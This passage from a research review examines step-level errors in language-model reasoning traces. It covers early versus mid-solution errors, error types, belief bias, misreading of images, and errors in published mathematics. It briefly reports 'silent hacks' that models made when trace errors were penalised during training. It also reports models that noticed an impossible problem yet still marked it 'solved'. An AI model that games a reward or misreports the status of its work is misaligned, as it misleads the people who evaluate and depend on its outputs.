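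Anyone comparing two versions of a model therefore needs to know whether the developer penalised errors in the traces during training. A lower step error rate is more convincing if the model also does better on a measure that does not depend on the trace. Google could detect the silent hacks because it also checked the solutions themselves for signs of hacking.

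## Which inferences fail, and where in the reasoning

Step labels can show where models tend to go wrong in a trace and what kinds of steps they get wrong. Both findings depend heavily on the problems in the collection and on the marking rules.

### Early errors and mid-solution errors

In *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng and colleagues found that a large proportion of first errors came early, in steps 0 to 3 for the two easier problem sets and steps 1 to 5 for the two Olympiad-level ones. Pandit and colleagues found that models writing Olympiad-level proofs tended to start correctly and go wrong in the middle. The first result comes from open Qwen and Llama models from 2024 and the second from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, so the difference might mean that newer models go longer without a mistake.

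However, Zheng and colleagues counted only first errors, while Pandit and colleagues counted every wrong step, including errors carried over from earlier steps. Many of the *PROCESSBENCH* solutions were also short. Faulty solutions to grade-school problems averaged 5.3 steps, so steps 0 to 3 cover most of a typical one.

A constant risk of error can produce both patterns. Suppose 50 traces have six steps and another 50 have twelve. In each trace, a step has a 15% chance of being wrong if all earlier steps were right, and every step after the first error counts as wrong.

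| Step | Traces that have this step | First errors | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 100 | 11 | 39 |
| 6 | 100 | 7 | 62 |
| 7 | 50 | 3 | 34 |
| 12 | 50 | 1 | 43 |

First errors seem to occur early because fewer traces are still free of errors at each later step. The number of wrong steps rises as errors carry over into later steps, peaks in the middle, and falls as the shorter traces end.

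Problem difficulty also complicates the comparison, because models write more steps on harder problems. In all four *PROCESSBENCH* sets, faulty solutions were longer on average than sound ones (8.6 steps against 7.4 on Omni-MATH). Late steps therefore come disproportionately from hard problems, and a high error rate among them may have little to do with their position. Separating the effects of difficulty and position would require measuring the hazard at each step on problems of similar difficulty. The puzzle and running-total experiments described earlier came closer to this, and both suggested that the risk rises as a run goes on.

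### What kinds of step go wrong

Sun and colleagues had annotators classify each first error in *LSR-Ben*, whose 3,595 solutions come from 15 models. The table's last column gives the range across five kinds of logic problem.

| Kind of first error | Computer science | Physics | Biology | Chemistry | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside knowledge | 27.1% | 19.6% | 43.5% | 13.0% | 0–5.5% |
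| Facts given in the problem | 21.1% | 12.3% | 5.8% | 9.7% | 0.5–13.3% |
| Computation | 3.0% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 46.5% | 0–6.9% |
| Logic | 39.2% | 44.1% | 26.2% | 28.6% | 80.7–94.5% |
| Other | 9.5% | 5.6% | 19.9% | 2.2% | 0–1.5% |

Logical errors dominate the last column largely because the logic problems leave little room for other kinds of error. FOLIO, the source of the deductive problems, was designed to require no outside knowledge. The shares also don't show how often each kind of error occurs. If a model makes two logical errors per hundred steps everywhere and three knowledge errors per hundred steps in biology, logical errors make up 40% of its errors in biology and 100% in a puzzle that requires no knowledge.

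The mix of errors can depend on the choice of problems, even within a single subject. For *ProJudge* (Ai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), experts labelled every step of solutions to 400 problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The ten models, which included GPT-4o, are now old. Reasoning errors were the most common, especially on competition problems, followed by misread images and miscalculations. Knowledge errors were more prominent in biology and chemistry, whereas in *LSR-Ben* chemistry has the smallest share of them among the four sciences. Overall, 21.6% of the steps were wrong, but the models' error rate must be higher, because the collection also includes reference solutions whose steps all count as right.

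Some of the most common complaints about proofs are that the writer left something out, and these complaints are easy to get wrong. Unjustified assumptions were a common failure in the Lean-checked proofs described earlier, but the audit cast doubt on many of those labels. Reports of missed cases can also be wrong. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 errors that an AI judge had reported in proofs from three runs of Claude Opus, and confirmed 26. In the other three, the judge had objected to a missing case about cubes, which a longer published proof covered but the statement being proved did not require.

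Models also start computing quantities before they know the inputs. This was the most common mistake Ye and colleagues found in their 2024 experiments with iGSM, the program-generated word problems described earlier. GPT-4 and GPT-4o made it too. However, the design of iGSM allows few other kinds of mistakes.

There is some evidence of the same fault in newer, small reasoning models. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) mapped how the steps depended on one another in traces from three open models with 7 or 14 billion parameters (*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*). Failed traces more often had steps that came before their prerequisites or combined many lines of reasoning at once. A classifier given only the pattern of links correctly predicted whether the final answer was right in 65% to 71% of cases, compared with 58% to 66%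 for a simple baseline. But a language model had inferred the links, and the pattern may be a sign of a hard problem as well as a cause of failure.

Sign errors are easier to locate. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) examines cases in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. In one, Qwen-2.5-72B computed every product in a determinant correctly but wrote a minus where the method required a plus, and got 323 instead of 83. Across two kinds of problem, five older open models wrongly wrote a minus 1,037 times and a plus 491 times. In four of the models, the researchers could reverse some of the errors by changing the model's activations at the point where it wrote the sign, but the same change did almost nothing in the fifth, Phi-4.

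Frontier models may still make this mistake. OpenAI withdrew three of 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts within a day of releasing them in October 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error* (Voss, 2026) attributes the withdrawals to one wrong sign that carried over into two dependent proofs. That account appeared on a minor news site and needs confirmation.

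### Misreading an image

A model that miscounts the mugs in a photograph and then subtracts correctly has made an error of perception, but its inference is valid. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. An AI judge, Claude Fable 5.2, attributed 73% of the 5,552 wrong answers to misreading an image. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path (31%) or miscounted objects (23%).

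A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, put the share at 72% and agreed with the first judge on the cause in 84% of cases. Human annotators only spot-checked the labels, and both judges were among the models under test. The 73% also depends on the choice of questions. 58% of them include images, and the designers wrote questions that made at least one model fail.

Longer reasoning evidently helps with inference much more than with perception, which supports the distinction between them. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into families of four close variants and measured how often a model would get every variant right on four attempts each. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low cut this score from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks.

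People and the models found different kinds of questions difficult. On the 315 candidate questions, human accuracy was lowest on mathematical and symbolic tasks (76%) and highest on vision (84%). On the final questions, the models scored 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks and 83% on vision. The two sets of questions differ, so only the order of the categories is comparable, but logical deduction was the hardest category for people and one that the models almost always got right.

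Models also failed 132 times to carry out simple text procedures, and 111 of these failures came from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the correct result step by step but then gave a different final answer, so the error was in the last step.

The line between perception and inference is partly a matter of definition. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual intuition tasks and attributes 53% to perception and 5% to abstract reasoning. Another 41% are failures of "latent inference", which concerns things that an image implies but does not show. Counting these as reasoning errors would raise the share of reasoning errors from 5% to about 46%.

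### Using matched problems to isolate the inference

A wrong step can come from missing knowledge or from a bad inference. Researchers can separate the two by giving a model two problems that need the same knowledge or have the same logical form and differ in one respect. Consider two arguments:

- All dogs are animals and all poodles are animals, so all poodles are dogs.
- All dogs are animals and all cats are animals, so all cats are dogs.

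Both arguments have the same invalid form, so someone who accepts the first and rejects the second must be relying on what they know about poodles and cats. Psychologists have long observed that people more readily accept a conclusion they already believe, and call this belief bias. Tests on such syllogisms have found similar effects in language models, at least older ones.

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) applied the idea to reading comprehension. It paired sentences such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed" with implausible ones of the same structure, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail", and nested the clauses up to six deep. DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without extended reasoning, did about equally well on both kinds when there were one or two nested clauses. At six, their average accuracy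 was more than 9 percentage points higher on the plausible sentences. On questions about the consequences of an action, however, they were less accurate on the plausible sentences.

Reasoning modes raised the models' accuracy, but in some traces the model still chose a likely event over the one the sentence described. The plausible and implausible sentences in each pair match in grammar but not in vocabulary. Some of the implausible ones use rare verbs such as "echolocated", which may account for part of the accuracy gap between the two types. A pilot with 24 people found no consistent advantage for plausible sentences.

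Models from late 2026 still sometimes solve the well-known version of an altered puzzle or accept a false premise. These errors made up 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*.

Irrelevant facts and reordered premises also lowered the accuracy of models from 2023 and 2024. *Humanity's First Exam* gives some more recent evidence. It has families of variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout while keeping the task the same. Across the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one question that the model ever got wrong, so a model that fails one variant usually has the ability to solve it. The results don't isolate the effect of reordering, but some variants are clearly harder than they look. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

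### Impossible problems reported as solved

In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 matched pairs of mechanics problems to test whether models reject a false premise. The second version in each pair changes one value or assumption to make the problem physically impossible. In one pair, the calculation shows the end of a beam lifting off its support, but the flawed version includes a gauge reading of downward movement. Solving the valid version shows that a model has the necessary knowledge. The prompts did not warn that a problem might be flawed, and every reply had to report "solved" or "cannot solve".

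Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 failed to reject a flawed problem in 12 of their 90 replies. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but in 11 of them the model answered a corrected problem and still reported the original as solved. On 14 of the 30 flawed problems, the older Claude Sonnet 5 instead ran a check that should have exposed the flaw and drew the wrong conclusion from it. In the beam problem, for example, it took the impossible reading as confirmation that the beam had stayed in contact.

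Sonnet 5 made a bad inference, while the three newer models mostly made a sound one but then gave the wrong status. AI raters sorted the replies into these groups without human validation, though numerical checks support the 11 corrected answers. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the failure, rejecting all 30 flawed problems. Weak problem-solving doesn't fully explain the failure, since Claude Opus 4.8 solved more of the 25 valid problems in a separate set than GPT-5.5 did (19 versus 16) but rejected far fewer flawed problems (7 versus 28).

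A follow-up by Yang and Wang (2026), *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, measured the models' calculations separately. It used beam problems with loads set known amounts above or below the point of collapse. When asked for the limit in ten separate questions, Opus 5 calculated it precisely enough every time. It also solved all 20 valid beam problems, but rejected only 1 of the 20 impossible ones. In one reply, it stated that a load 30% beyond the limit exceeded the collapse load, then reported the problem as solved.

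Part of the explanation was that the problem left an assumption about the beam's support unstated, and most of the impossible loads were possible under another reading. With the assumption stated, Opus 5 still rejected only 4 of 20. But when asked only whether the load was feasible, on new designs, it rejected all 20 impossible beams and accepted all 20 valid ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash did the same. A step judge that checked only the mechanics could pass every line of such a trace and miss the false report at the end.

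### What happens after an error

The sign errors in Agarwal and colleagues' study spread in the simplest way, because the model carries a wrong value through correct arithmetic. The researchers kept only solutions in which the sign alone was wrong, so we can't tell from their data whether one mistake makes another more likely. The experiments with altered histories described earlier are better evidence that it can, at least in models that do not reason before each answer.

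A model may have the information it needs to correct an error but not use it. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, a probe of the model's activations identified with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to be computed. When the model had just started computing a quantity too early, the probe detected the error about 60% of the time. Letting the model rewrite each sentence the probe flagged improved its accuracy. Training the model from the start on mistakes followed by corrections worked better, but making small adjustments to an already trained model with such examples did not help much.

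Frontier models can do well when they start a proof again. Claude Opus wrote new proofs for the 26 cases where experts had confirmed an error, and none fell into the error class. This suggests that the errors were slips rather than gaps in ability, though it doesn't show that the model would have noticed them on its own.

Repairs can also fail. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro drafted and then repaired after OSVerify, an AI proof checker, found a major error. Three more AI reviews found nothing wrong with the new version, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

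### How published mathematics compares

Published mathematics also contains errors, and several checks in 2026 give a rough idea of how many. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) describes a study in which GPT-6.1 Sol searched for counterexamples to the main theorems of papers on arXiv, a site where mathematicians post work before refereeing. Among 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, the study reported major errors, meaning that a central claim needed reworking, in about 6% and easily repaired errors in 30%. Among 137 papers from the next two months, it reported major errors in two (1.5%). By then, many authors may have been running AI checks before posting.

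Refereed papers contain errors too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translated theorems from 50 papers in that leading journal into Lean and used AI models to audit the results. In 7 of the papers, the theorem was false as stated because an assumption was missing, though most of the missing assumptions were trivial. The audit also found mistakes in the dataset's own translations of 11 others. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) used AI to check a few dozen papers. The AI reported a mistake in five, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five by hand.

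The figures for AI-written mathematics vary just as much with the method. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 14 results that had needed repairs within four days of the release, besides the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviewed 18 assessments of ten results announced in August and found no confirmed error remaining in a principal result, although some assessments were less thorough than others.

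None of this shows whether people or models make more errors per step. A search for counterexamples can find a false theorem but not a bad proof of a true one, while a line-by-line check can find both. Some of the newer arXiv papers are partly AI-written, and AI checkers may not find errors equally well in human and AI writing. In a fair comparison, the same referees would mark every step of human and AI proofs of similar difficulty, using the same rules and without seeing the authors' names.
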